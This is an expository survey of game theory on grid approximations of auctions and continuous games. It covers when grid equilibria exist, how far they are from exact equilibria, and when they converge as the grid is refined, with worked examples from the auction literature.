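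On the grid with an even N, the bidder's payoff is Na/2 ticks, and a lies between 0 and 2/N, so he earns between zero and one tick. With a prize of $4 and bids in whole cents, that is at most one cent, very close to the continuous auction's payoff of zero. But the bidding can differ from that in the continuous auction. In one of the grid equilibria, both bidders use only odd numbers of cents, each with probability 1/200. Nash's theorem gives no reason to choose the uniform equilibrium over this one or any of the others.

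Auctions with continuous bids can also have more than one equilibrium. With three equal bidders and a prize worth 1, Baye and colleagues found a continuum of equilibria. In one, each bidder bids at most x with probability √x, so a bid of x beats both rivals with probability x. In another, one bidder always bids 0 and the other two bid uniformly between 0 and 1. Every bidder's expected payoff is zero in every equilibrium of this auction.

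### Private information with finitely many types

The grid argument extends to Bayesian games with finitely many types. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each value the item at 0 or 8 ticks, independently and with equal probability. They bid whole numbers of ticks from 0 to 8, and a coin toss settles ties. A pure strategy is a function from values to bids, such as "bid 0 if the item is worth 0 and 3 if it is worth 8", so each bidder has 9 × 9 = 81 pure strategies.

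Two such strategies, one per bidder, determine the outcome for each of the four possible pairs of values. Averaging over the pairs gives each bidder's expected payoff. The auction is now an ordinary finite game with 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of pure strategies, so Nash's theorem applies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the 81 functions, but it affects payoffs only through the chance of each bid at each value, so we can describe it as a separate lottery over bids for each value. John Harsányi showed in 1967 that every finite Bayesian game has an equilibrium.

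This auction has no pure equilibrium. In any equilibrium, a bidder who values the item at 0 bids 0. If either bidder bid more at that value, the one with the higher such bid would sometimes pay for a worthless item. A bidder with value 8 therefore beats a low-value rival by bidding 1. If his high-value rival would bid 1, his best reply is 2; against 2 it is 3, and against 3 it is 4. Against 4, outbidding the rival with 5 would earn him 3 ticks, but bidding 1 and winning only against the low-value rival earns 3.5. The best replies cycle from 1 up to 4 and back to 1, so no two bids are best replies to each other.

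The auction does have a symmetric mixed equilibrium. A bidder with value 8 bids 1 with probability 2/9, 3 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/9. These bids win with probabilities 5/9, 7/9 and 35/36. Each bid earns an average profit of 35/9 ticks, or about 3.9. A bid of 2 would earn only 33/9, so these bidders never bid 2.

*On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) shows that some first-price auctions with finitely many values and bids lack even approximate pure equilibria when ε is small. These finite auctions always have mixed equilibria, though. One can also prove this by treating each type as a separate player who chooses a single bid, then applying Nash's theorem. The auction above then has four players with nine actions each. If values come from a continuum, there are infinitely many such players, and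 Nash's theorem does not apply.

### When types form a continuum

Auction models usually let a bidder's value be any number in an interval. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that such a game has a mixed equilibrium if it meets one condition on payoffs and one on information. A finite set of actions always satisfies the payoff condition, as *Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* (2021) points out, so if bids are restricted to a grid, only the information condition needs checking.

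That condition is called absolutely continuous information. It compares the true joint distribution of the players' types with one in which each player's type has the same distribution but the types are independent. Any event that would have probability zero if the types were independent must also have probability zero under the true distribution.

Independent types satisfy the condition because the two distributions are then the same. Correlated types can also satisfy it, as in the example of imperfectly correlated, normally distributed types in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025). The condition always holds with countably many types. It fails if two bidders observe the same continuously distributed signal, because their signals are then equal with probability one, whereas two independent draws from that distribution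 are equal with probability zero.

A shared signal can make expected payoffs discontinuous even when the players have only two actions. Suppose two players see the same random number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and each plays L if its nth digit is 0 and R if it is 1, so they always choose the same action. As n grows, the nth digit depends less and less on the size of the number, and each player's strategy converges weakly to tossing a fair coin whatever the number is. In the limit the players toss separate coins, so they match only half the time. If each player gets 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, the expected payoff is 1 for every n but 1/2 in the limit. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, trace a range of failures of equilibrium existence to this kind of lost coordination. If the players saw independent numbers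 instead, they would match half the time both for every n and in the limit.

Milgrom and Weber's condition allows one to replace correlated types with independent ones by adjusting the payoffs, as Greinecker and colleagues explain. Suppose each of two bidders has a high or a low type with equal probability, and their types agree with probability 0.8. Both types are then high with probability 0.4, whereas independent types would both be high with probability 0.25, so the payoffs for that case are multiplied by 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. For each case in which the types disagree, the factor is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. Independent types with the adjusted payoffs give the same expected payoffs as the original correlated types, so the equilibria are the same. For a continuum of types the factor is a density, and Milgrom and Weber's condition ensures that it exists. It does not exist when the bidders share a continuous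 signal, because their signals then match with probability one, whereas independent signals would match with probability zero, and no finite factor can correct for that.

The school-choice paper applies the theorem to students who have finitely many actions and never share the same type. Its model draws types independently and discards any draw in which two students have the same type. Any event with zero probability under independent draws still has zero probability after this step, so the information condition holds. With a small change to the proof, the paper also obtains a symmetric equilibrium.

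A game that fails the condition can still have an equilibrium. For example, if two players see the same number and that number doesn't affect their payoffs, they can ignore it and play an equilibrium of the underlying finite game.

### Hellman's game without approximate equilibria

In 2003 Robert Simon published a three-player Bayesian game with finitely many actions, a continuum of states and no equilibrium. The game does have ε-equilibria for every positive ε. Hellman (2014), in *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria*, found a simpler game that lacks these too. Its two players each choose between the actions U and D.

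In Hellman's 2012 version, a type amounts to a counter and an infinite sequence of 1s and −1s, as random as coin tosses. Each type's payoff depends on the action of one type of the other player, which we can call its successor. The successor's counter is one higher, and its sequence is the same with the first entry removed. Apart from a constant factor, the payoffs are as follows.

| Sequence starts with | Own action | Successor plays U | Successor plays D |
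|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −1 | U | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −1 | D | 1 | 0 |

A type does best to copy its successor if its sequence starts with 1 and to do the opposite if it starts with −1.

Mixed strategies do not help. A type that starts with 1 will mix only if its successor plays U with probability exactly 0.3, and a type that starts with −1 only if that probability is exactly 0.7. Each successor is shared by two types, one starting with 1 and the other with −1, so at most one of them can mix, and only if the successor also mixes. The share of types that mix at one value of the counter is therefore at most half the share at the next value, a quarter of the share at the one after, and so on, so it must be zero.

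Almost every type, then, either copies or opposes its successor, so changing any single entry of a sequence, however far along, reverses the type's action. But a strategy has a well-defined expected payoff only if it is measurable, and a measurable strategy can be predicted to any desired accuracy from finitely many entries. Suppose the first 100 entries gave the right action for 90% of types. Reversing the 101st entry in every sequence would leave the predictions unchanged but reverse all the actions, so only 10% would be right. The altered sequences have the same distribution as the originals, however, so 90% should still be right. This contradiction shows that no measurable equilibrium exists.

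Hellman's construction also rules out measurable ε-equilibria for ε below 1/100. The game has equilibria in non-measurable strategies, but nobody can construct such a strategy explicitly or calculate its expected payoff. Milgrom and Weber's theorem does not apply because each type puts all its probability on a few of the other player's types. Kojevnikov and Song confirm that the theorem's condition fails in a compact version of the game, where each type is certain of the other player's type.

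In these ε-equilibria, every type must be within ε of its best payoff. If only the average gain from deviating over all types has to be small, Hellman's game does have approximate equilibria. Types with high counters are very unlikely, so they can all play U, and the types with lower counters can then copy or oppose their successors one step at a time. *A Bayesian game without ϵ-equilibria* (Simon and Tomkowicz, 2018) constructs a three-player game with no approximate equilibrium of even this weaker kind for small ε.

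### How a paper on simultaneous auctions uses the grid

In a simultaneous auction, several items are sold at once and each bidder bids separately on each item. Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, studied bidders whose private valuations are independent and who never value two sets of items together at more than the sum of their separate values. They proved that every equilibrium achieves, on average, at least half of the greatest possible total value under first-price rules, and at least a quarter under second-price rules if bidders do not overbid too much. These bounds are informative only if an equilibrium exists, so an appendix examines whether one does.

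The argument begins with the finite case, in which all values and bids lie between 0 and 1 and are multiples of some small tick. Each bidder then has finitely many possible valuations and lists of bids. With two items and a tick of 0.1, for example, a bidder has 11 × 11 = 121 possible lists of bids. Nash's theorem therefore guarantees that this auction has an equilibrium, however small the tick is.

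Feldman and colleagues warn against concluding that the continuous auction also has an equilibrium. They describe a first-price auction for a single item that is worth 0.5 to bidder 1 and 1 to bidder 2, where bidder 1 wins ties. On a grid with a tick of 0.1, it is an equilibrium for bidder 1 to bid 0.5 and bidder 2 to bid 0.6. With continuous bids, bidder 2 would want to bid just above 0.5, but no such bid is best.

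The continuous auction in that example has no pure equilibrium, but it does have a mixed one, in which bidder 1 picks a bid uniformly between 0 and 1/2 and bidder 2 bids 1/2. Bidder 2 wins with probability one and earns 1/2. A lower bid b would win with probability 2b and earn 2b(1 − b), which is less than 1/2. Bidder 1 always loses, but to win he would have to pay at least 1/2 for an item worth 1/2 to him. The warning is still correct, because the location game has an equilibrium on every finite grid but none with continuous actions.

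When all the bidders know each other's values, a 1990 theorem by Leo Simon and William Zame guarantees an equilibrium for a suitably chosen tie-breaking rule. Feldman and colleagues could not find an extension of the theorem that covers the bidders in their auctions when valuations are private. They therefore present their efficiency results as applying most directly to "discrete approximations" of the continuous auction, and leave open whether the continuous auction always has an equilibrium.

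## At a given grid size, how close is a grid equilibrium to an equilibrium of the original game?

In a grid equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another action on the grid. The original game also allows the actions in between, and a player may gain by switching to one of those. The most that any player can gain by switching is the smallest ε for which the grid equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the original game.

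This gain can be large if the grid leaves out important actions. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, give the extreme example of an auction in which everyone may only bid zero. Nobody can switch to another bid, so a program that searches only the permitted bids will find an exact equilibrium. They call this the false precision problem. If there are two bidders and a coin toss settles ties, a bidder who values the item at 1 earns 1/2 on average in this equilibrium, but he could earn almost 1 in the original auction by bidding slightly more than zero.

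### Payoffs that change gradually

Suppose each player's payoff changes by at most L per unit change in his own action, whatever the others do, and every action lies within δ of some grid point. Then every grid equilibrium is an Lδ-equilibrium of the original game.

To see why, let a be any action the player might switch to, and let a′ be the nearest grid point. Replacing a with a′ lowers his payoff by at most Lδ whatever actions the others take, so it lowers his average payoff by at most Lδ when they randomise. The grid equilibrium gives him at least as much as a′ would, so he can gain at most Lδ by switching to a. If the players are only in an η-equilibrium of the grid game, the same argument shows that he can gain at most η + Lδ.

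In the game of the chaser and the runner, the payoff is the distance between two points, so L = 1. Suppose both must choose from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every point from 0 to 1 is within 0.1 of a grid point. In one grid equilibrium, the chaser picks 0.5 and the runner picks 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, which gives an average distance of 0.4. In the original game, the runner could get 0.5 by moving to 0 or 1, a gain of 0.1, which equals the bound.

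When payoffs jump, no number L works. But the proof only requires each action to have a nearby grid action, not necessarily the nearest, that does almost as well against everything the other players might do on the grid.

The location game has such grid actions. In *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, Bich and Laraki (2017) describe an earlier version of this game, in which the street runs from 0 to 4 and the border between the two players is at 3. With a tick of 1/n, the grid game has an equilibrium in which player 1 locates at 3 − 1/n and player 2 at 3. Player 1 can round any point between 3 − 1/n and 3 down to 3 − 1/n, away from the border. His share falls by half the distance he moves, so he loses at most half a tick. Bich and Laraki confirm that this profile is a 1/(2n)-equilibrium of the original game.

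The Sion–Wolfe game has no such grid actions. Let g be the last grid point below 1/2, and suppose the minimiser sometimes picks g and sometimes picks 1. The maximiser gets a payoff of 1 against both by picking a number between g and 1/2. If he rounds it down to g, he only ties against g, and if he rounds it up to 1/2, he only ties against 1. A finer grid does not help, because the game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/21.

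### Rounding a bid up

In first-price and all-pay auctions with private values, a bidder can gain at most δ by deviating from a grid equilibrium to a bid off the grid, where δ is the largest gap between neighbouring grid bids. This holds if the grid includes 0 and reaches the highest value that any bidder may have. Suppose a bidder considers an off-grid bid b, and let b′ be the next grid point above it. His rivals bid only on the grid, so b never ties. The higher bid b′ beats every bid that b beats, may also win some ties at b′, and costs at most δ more.

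Write P(b) for the bidder's chance of winning with b, and v for his value. In a first-price auction, if b′ is no higher than v,

(v − b′)P(b′) ≥ (v − b′)P(b) = (v − b)P(b) − (b′ − b)P(b) ≥ (v − b)P(b) − δ.

So b earns at most δ more than b′, and b′ earns no more than the bidder's equilibrium payoff.

If b′ is higher than v, the first step fails, because the bidder would lose money on every extra win. In that case, b earns at most zero if it is at least v, and at most v − b, which is less than δ, if it is below v. A bid of 0 never loses money, so the bidder's equilibrium payoff is at least zero, and switching to b again gains less than δ.

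In an all-pay auction, a bidder with value v who bids b and wins with probability P(b) has payoff vP(b) − b. Rounding b up to a grid bid b′ raises his payment by at most δ and cannot lower his chance of winning, so his payoff falls by at most δ. This holds even when b′ exceeds v, because he pays his bid whether or not he wins, and so an extra win never hurts him.

Every grid equilibrium of these auctions is therefore a δ-equilibrium of the original auction, and the bound holds for each type separately. The bound does not depend on the number of bidders, the distribution of values or how the auction breaks ties. It also holds if the grid stops below the highest value, as long as rivals never use the grid's highest bid, because that bid then wins for certain and nobody needs to bid more.

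Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) use a similar argument for discrete first-price auctions to shorten a long list of permitted bids. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into M equal parts and keep only the lowest permitted bid in each part. They claim in a lemma that an equilibrium with the short list is a 1/M-equilibrium with the long one. The proof compares each discarded bid with the nearest remaining bid, above or below, but this does not always prove the bound. Suppose ten bidders each value an item at 1 and may bid 0, 0.1 or 1. With M = 2, only 0 and 1 remain, and it is an equilibrium for everyone to bid 0 and earn 0.1 on average. With the full list, a bidder could bid 0.1 and earn 0.9, a gain of 0.8, which exceeds the lemma's bound of 0.5. The bound fails because the next remaining bid above 0.1 is 1. If the original bids are evenly spaced, rounding a bid up raises it by less than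 1/M, and the lemma's bound is correct.

### A first-price auction with three bids

Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They may bid 0, 1/4 or 1/2, and a coin toss settles ties. We can look for an equilibrium in which each bidder bids 0 if their value is below some threshold t and 1/4 if it is above t.

A bid of 0 wins only if the rival also bids 0 and loses the coin toss, which has probability t/2. A bid of 1/4 beats a rival who bids 0 and wins half the ties, so it wins with probability t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2. A bidder whose value is exactly t must find the two bids equally good:

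t × t/2 = (t − 1/4)(1 + t)/2.

The solution is t = 1/3. The table shows how each bid then does, including two that are not on the grid.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Payoff with value v | Payoff with value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | v/6 | 0.17 |
| Just over 0 | 1/3 | almost v/3 | almost 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 2(v − 1/4)/3 | 0.50 |
| Just over 1/4 | 1 | almost v − 1/4 | almost 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 1 | v − 1/2 | 0.50 |

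No bidder can gain by switching to another bid on the grid, because a bidder with value 1 is indifferent between 1/4 and 1/2, and everyone else strictly prefers not to bid 1/2. In the original auction, the bidder with value 1 can bid just over 1/4, win for certain and earn almost 3/4 instead of 1/2. The tick is 1/4, so he gains almost a full tick, and no bound smaller than one tick is correct for all first-price auctions. The same is true of all-pay auctions. If the prize is worth four ticks and both bidders use only bids of one and three ticks, each earns nothing on average but could earn almost a full tick by bidding just over one.

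With continuous bids, each bidder bids half his value in equilibrium. If the rival does so, a bid of b up to 1/2 wins with probability 2b and earns 2b(v − b) on average, which is highest at b = v/2. On the grid, a bidder with value 1 bids 1/4 instead of 1/2, and one with a value just under 1/3 bids 0 instead of almost 1/6.

A finer grid brings both the payoffs and the bids closer. Let t_k be the value at which a bidder switches from k − 1 ticks to k ticks. In this auction the indifference conditions simplify to

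1/t_k + 1/t_{k+1} = 1/(kδ),

and the last threshold is 1, the highest possible value. With a tick of 1/8, the highest bid in regular use is 3/8. Working down from the top gives thresholds of 3/5, 3/7 and 3/17, so bidders with values below 3/17 bid 0, those between 3/17 and 3/7 bid 1/8, those between 3/7 and 3/5 bid 1/4, and the rest bid 3/8. A bidder with value 1 again earns 1/2, and he could earn almost 5/8 by bidding just over 3/8. His possible gain has halved with the tick, from 1/4 to 1/8. The largest difference between a grid bid and half the bidder's value has halved as well, also from 1/4 to 1/8.

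Such a simple recipe is unusual. According to *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026), economists have formulas for symmetric equilibria when bids are continuous but no general formula when they are discrete. The paper's method for other distributions also finds the thresholds from the top down, after guessing what the highest type earns in equilibrium.

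One can also turn the continuous solution into an approximate equilibrium of the grid game. In the three-bid auction, a bidder who rounds half of their value down to the grid bids 0 if the value is below 1/2 and 1/4 if it is above. Against a rival who does this, a bidder with a value just under 1/2 earns almost 1/8 by bidding 0 and could earn almost 3/16 by bidding 1/4. No bidder with a different value can gain more by switching to another grid bid, so the rounded strategies form a 1/16-equilibrium of the grid game. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this method bid densification and bounds its error for symmetric bidders. The bound depends on both the tick and the density of the values. If the density stays between fixed limits and the tick is smaller than 1/n², where n is the number of bidders,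 the error shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/n.

### When winning a tie is bad news

Rounding up can fail with interdependent values. The higher bid may win extra ties, and a rival bidding that much may mean the item is worth less than the bidder thought.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to run or not. Bidder 1 does not know whether it runs, and it is worth 10 to him if it does and nothing if it does not. Bidder 2 knows whether it runs but only wants the parts, which are worth 4 to him either way. The auction is first-price, a coin toss settles ties, and the tick δ is at most 1 and divides 4 exactly.

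On this grid, the game has an equilibrium in which bidder 1 bids 4 and bidder 2 bids 4 − δ if the car runs and 4 if it does not. Bidder 2 cannot win at a price below 4, so he earns nothing whatever he bids and has no reason to change. Bidder 1 wins for certain if the car runs, which adds (10 − 4)/2 = 3 to his expected payoff. If it does not run, he ties and pays 4 for a worthless car half the time, which subtracts 1 and leaves him with 2. If he bid 4 − δ, he would win only half the time when the car runs, and earn about 1.5. If he bid 4 + δ, he would always win a car worth 5 on average, and earn less than 1.

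In the original auction, bidder 1 could bid between 4 − δ and 4. He would then win only when the car runs and would earn more than 3, a gain of more than 1 however small the tick is. If he rounds such a bid up to 4, he pays at most one tick more when the car runs, but he also wins when it does not.

Auction theory usually assumes that a high bid from a rival is a sign that the item is worth more. Under that assumption, rounding up still works against a single rival. The cars that bidder 1 wins at a tie would be worth at least as much on average as those he wins anyway, so the extra wins could hurt him only if the original bid was worth less than one tick to him.

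### A grid for values as well as bids

A computer cannot store a separate bid for every value in an interval, so programs that compute equilibria often put the values on a grid too. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, prove a bound for this case. They divide each bidder's possible values into cells and choose one value to represent each cell, giving it the probability of the whole cell. After solving the resulting finite game, they extend the solution to the original auction by using each representative value's strategy for every value in its cell.

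Let δ_v be the greatest distance from a value to its representative, and δ_b the greatest distance a bid must move when rounded up or down to the grid. By the theorem, an ε-equilibrium of the finite game becomes an equilibrium of the original auction with an error of ε plus an amount proportional to δ_v + δ_b. The theorem covers single-item auctions that meet the following conditions.

- Values and bids come from closed intervals, and each bidder's payoff depends on his own value but not on what the others know.
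- Values may be correlated, but they must meet Milgrom and Weber's information condition, and the density that this condition provides must change gradually.
- Payments change gradually with the bids and never fall when a bidder raises his own bid. The utility that a bidder gets from money also changes gradually and never falls as he gets more.
- Only a highest bidder can win, and raising a bid never lowers the chance of winning. At a tie, the difference between what a bidder pays if he wins and what he pays if he loses depends only on his own bid.

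First-price, second-price and all-pay auctions satisfy the conditions on payments. So does the war of attrition, a variant of the all-pay auction in which the winner pays only the second-highest bid.

The proof is again a rounding argument. Bichler and colleagues take a bidder's best reply in the original auction and round each bid up if winning at that price is worthwhile for him, and down otherwise. They show that this lowers his expected payoff only slightly. The rounded strategy is available in the finite game, where it earns him at most ε more than his equilibrium strategy. Replacing each value by its representative changes expected payoffs by at most a multiple of δ_v, so nearly the same bound holds in the original auction.

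For a first-price auction with independent values and bidders who maximise expected profit, the proof bounds the error by ε + 4δ_b + 3δ_v. Bichler and colleagues normally use 64 evenly spaced points. If values and bids both run from 0 to 1 and each value is represented by the nearest point, δ_b is 1/63 and δ_v is 1/126, so the guaranteed error is about 0.09 even if the finite game is solved exactly. This guarantee is weak, since with two bidders and uniform values a bidder earns only 1/6 on average in the continuous equilibrium. Actual errors can be much smaller. In one first-price auction, the strategies Bichler and colleagues computed earned only 0.2% to 0.5% less than the exact equilibrium strategy against a rival who used the exact equilibrium, although the theorem does not cover that auction because the item's value depends on both bidders' information.

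The theorem also limits only a bidder's average gain over his possible values, as in the weaker kind of ε-equilibrium that Hellman's game does have. In the three-bid auction, a bidder with value 1 can gain almost 0.25, but the average gain over all values is about 0.10. In the 2025 paper, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues regard the averaged version as less natural for auctions, where a bidder knows his value when he bids.

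### Checking a candidate equilibrium

A general bound has to allow for the worst case. One can instead compute a candidate equilibrium by any method, then measure how much a bidder could gain by deviating from it in the original game. Bosshard and colleagues developed such a method for combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on bundles of items.

There are infinitely many types to check, so the method requires each bidder's strategy to be constant over intervals of values, as a grid strategy normally is. If a bidder wants only one bundle and the other bidders' strategies are fixed, each bid gives him the same chance of winning and the same expected payment whatever his value is. His expected payoff from that bid is therefore a straight line when plotted against his value. His best possible payoff at each value is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve. Between any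 two values, this curve lies on or below the straight line that joins its end points.

Within each interval, the candidate strategy's payoff therefore lies on a straight line, and the best possible payoff lies on or below another. The gap between two straight lines is greatest at one end of the interval, so it is enough to compute the best possible payoff at the ends.

In the three-bid auction, only the values 0, 1/3 and 1 need checking. A bidder with value 0 cannot gain by changing his bid. At value 1/3 he earns 1/18 and could earn almost 1/9 by bidding just over 0, a gain of almost 1/18. At value 1 he earns 1/2 and could earn almost 3/4, a gain of almost 1/4. The method therefore gives an error of at most 1/4 for every type, which is the smallest bound possible.

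When a bidder wants several different bundles, the intervals become boxes with one dimension for each bundle, and Bosshard and colleagues check the corners. Their theorem makes no assumptions about how the auction allocates items or sets prices. It requires values to be bounded and independent, and a bidder's payoff to be the value of what he wins minus what he pays. If values are correlated, a bidder can infer something about his rivals' bids from his own value, so his payoff from a fixed bid is no longer linear in his value. The method then gives only an estimate, the largest gain found at a dense set of values, and the true error could be larger.

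Bosshard and colleagues compared this estimate with the upper bound in eight auctions with independent values. Each auction had two items and three bidders, two of whom wanted one item each while the third wanted both. The two figures were very close with 512 values checked, and with 8,192 they agreed to within the computer's numerical precision.

The upper bound depends on finding the best bid at each value. If the search in the three-bid auction tried only 0, 1/4 and 1/2, it would find no gain. Bosshard and colleagues use a numerical search that may miss the best bid, and they estimate expected payoffs from random samples. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, point out that the theorem does not account for either source of error.

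*Non-decreasing payment rules* make this search easier. Under such a rule, a bidder who raises his bid never pays less unless the allocation changes. So if several bids would win him the same items in every case, he needs to consider only the lowest. *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (2022) uses this to compute approximate equilibria with a guaranteed ε. However, the payment rule that combinatorial auctions most often use in practice lacks this property.

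Pieroth and Sandholm instead estimate the possible gains from samples of values and bids, and prove a bound on the estimate's error. They try only a finite grid of alternative bids, so they must also bound how much a bidder could gain by bidding between grid points. To do this, they assume that a bidder's bid changes neither too quickly nor too slowly with his value. Rivals' bids are then spread out, so few can fall between two neighbouring grid points. Grid equilibria do not satisfy this condition, since many types make the same bid. In the three-bid auction, two-thirds of all types bid exactly 1/4. For strategies that do satisfy it, the guarantee holds for every type if values are independent, and on average over types if they are interdependent.

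### Near-optimal does not mean near an equilibrium

All these results bound what a player could gain by deviating, but they don't guarantee that the strategies are close to those of an exact equilibrium.

A one-player game shows the difference. Suppose the player chooses a number a from 0 to 1 and receives εa. His only optimal action is 1. He loses only ε by choosing 0, so 0 is an ε-equilibrium, even though it is as far from 1 as any action can be.

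A grid can produce this kind of mistake. Suppose the payoff rises from 0 at a = 0 to 0.05 at a = 0.05, falls back to 0 at a = 0.1, and then climbs slowly to 0.01 at a = 1. A player limited to multiples of 0.1 picks 1. He earns 0.04 less than the maximum, which is within the bound for gradual payoffs, but his action is far from the best one, 0.05.

In auctions, payoffs are often nearly flat around the best bid. In the continuous first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values, a bidder who bids d more or less than half his value loses only 2d² in expected payoff. An error of 0.07 in the bid lowers his expected payoff by about 0.01. Bosshard and colleagues found a similar pattern in auctions with known exact equilibria. Their computed strategies had a payoff error of at most 0.00001, but the bids differed from the exact equilibrium by up to 0.0039.

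Larger differences also occur. Bichler and colleagues tested several algorithms on a second-price auction in which three bidders share the same unknown value. With two of these algorithms, the computed strategy earned within about 0.1% of what the exact equilibrium strategy earned. But its bids typically differed from the exact equilibrium bids, which range from 0 to 1, by 0.20 for one algorithm and 0.44 for the other. Bichler and colleagues explain that the algorithm with the 0.20 difference got bids wrong mainly for bidders with low estimates of the value, where mistakes have little effect on payoffs.

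There may also be no exact equilibrium to be near, as in the location game.

Conversely, a player can gain a lot by deviating from strategies that are very close to an exact equilibrium. Suppose an item is worth $10 to bidder 1 and $4 to bidder 2 in a first-price auction where bidder 1 wins ties. Both bidding $4 is an equilibrium. If bidder 1 bids $3.99 instead, he loses the item and could gain $6 by raising his bid by one cent. For this reason, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2026) prove separately that the approximate solutions they compute from the formula for continuous bids are ε-equilibria.

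## As the grid gets finer, when do its equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the original game?

If payoffs are continuous, any limit of grid equilibria as the grid gets finer is an equilibrium of the original game. If payoffs jump, the limit is still an equilibrium in some games but not in others, and it can fail to be one even in very simple auctions.

A sequence of grids becomes fine if, for each player, the greatest distance from an action to the nearest grid point shrinks to zero.

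### Continuous payoffs

Suppose the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. Compactness ensures that, for any positive distance, some finite grid has a point within that distance of every action. By Nash's theorem, the nth grid game has an equilibrium, σⁿ. Let u_i(σⁿ) be player i's expected payoff in this equilibrium, and let u_i(a, σⁿ) be player i's expected payoff from playing a while the others follow σⁿ.

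1. Find a limit. The mixed strategies over a compact set of actions form a compact set under weak convergence, so player 1's grid strategies have a subsequence that converges. Within that subsequence, player 2's strategies have a subsequence that converges too, and so on through all the players. This gives a profile σ that the grid equilibria approach along some sequence of ever finer grids.
2. Take the payoffs to the limit. If actions are numbers in an interval, some polynomial in the players' actions lies within any chosen error of the payoff function. Players randomise independently, so the average of a term such as x²y is the average of x² times the average of y. Both averages converge because the strategies converge weakly, so u_i(σⁿ) converges to u_i(σ). For other compact action sets, sums of products of continuous functions replace the polynomials.
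3. Take the deviations to the limit. Let a be any action of player i and aⁿ the grid point nearest to it. Since σⁿ is an equilibrium of the grid game, u_i(aⁿ, σⁿ) ≤ u_i(σⁿ). As the grid gets finer, the difference between playing aⁿ and playing a shrinks to zero whatever the others do, because a continuous function on a compact set cannot become arbitrarily steep over short distances. In the limit, therefore, u_i(a, σ) ≤ u_i(σ).

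No player can gain by deviating from σ, so σ is an equilibrium. This proves Glicksberg's theorem for action sets on which distance is defined, using Nash's theorem instead of Kakutani's. The proof also works if σⁿ is only an ε-equilibrium of the grid game, as long as ε shrinks to zero.

In the chaser-and-runner game, the equilibrium on the five-point grid has a counterpart on any grid made of the midpoints of n equal parts of the interval, with n odd. The average distance at this equilibrium is 1/2 − 1/(2n). As n grows, the strategies converge to the equilibrium in which the runner picks 0 or 1, and the distance converges to 1/2.

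The whole sequence of grid equilibria need not converge. Dilmé (2023), in *Approximability of Infinite Games*, gives the example of a single player who picks a number s from 0 to 1 and receives (s − 1/2)². Both 0 and 1 are optimal. If the grids alternately leave out 0 and 1, the player's best choice alternates between 1 and 0. Each of these two subsequences converges to an optimal action, as the proof requires, but the full sequence does not converge. If the original game has only one equilibrium, the full sequence must converge to it, because any subsequence that stayed away from it would have a further subsequence converging to a second equilibrium.

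### Where the proof can fail

If payoffs jump, a subsequence of the grid equilibria still converges to a limit σ, because that step uses only compactness. We can choose the subsequence so that each player's equilibrium payoff also converges to some number v_i. The limit σ is then an equilibrium if two conditions hold.

- Equilibrium payoffs survive the limit. Each player's payoff in σ is at least v_i.
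- Payoffs to deviations do not jump up at the limit. For any action a, the grids contain actions that earn at least u_i(a, σ) in the limit against the other players' grid strategies.

In a grid equilibrium, no grid action earns a player more than the equilibrium payoff. Suppose that as the grid gets finer, the equilibria converge to σ and player i's equilibrium payoffs converge to v_i. If the payoff from deviating to an action a does not jump up in the limit, then u_i(a, σ) is at most v_i. If the equilibrium payoff does not drop in the limit, then v_i is at most u_i(σ). When both conditions hold for every player and every action, no deviation from σ is profitable, so σ is an equilibrium of the original game.

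In the location game, equilibrium payoffs are not preserved in the limit, because firm 1's share drops from almost 0.8 to a half when both firms open at 0.8.

A one-player game shows how the payoff from a deviation can jump up. Suppose a player chooses a number a from 0 to 1 and receives 1 if a is exactly 1/3 and a/2 otherwise. On a grid of tenths, hundredths or thousandths, he chooses 1 and earns 1/2. His payoff is still 1/2 in the limit, but in the original game he could earn 1 by choosing 1/3, which is not on any of these grids.

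Measuring distance by payoffs avoids both problems. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, who proposed this in 1986, defined the distance between two strategies as the largest difference that switching between them can make to any player's payoff. If grids become fine in this sense, limits of ε-equilibria with ε shrinking to zero are always equilibria. But many games have no such grids. In one example, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and the larger number wins a prize of 1. As Dilmé points out, any two different numbers are a distance of 1 apart, because a rival's number may lie between them. No finite grid can therefore come close to every number.

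### A first-price auction with known values

Suppose two bidders compete for an item in a first-price auction. Bidder 1 values it at 2 and bidder 2 values it at 1. Both know these values, and a coin toss settles ties. On a grid with a tick of 0.1, bids of 1 by bidder 1 and 0.9 by bidder 2 form an equilibrium. Bidder 1 earns 1. If he bid 0.9 he would tie and earn 0.55 on average, and if he bid less he would lose. Bidder 2 earns nothing, and he could win only by paying at least 1 for an item worth 1 to him.

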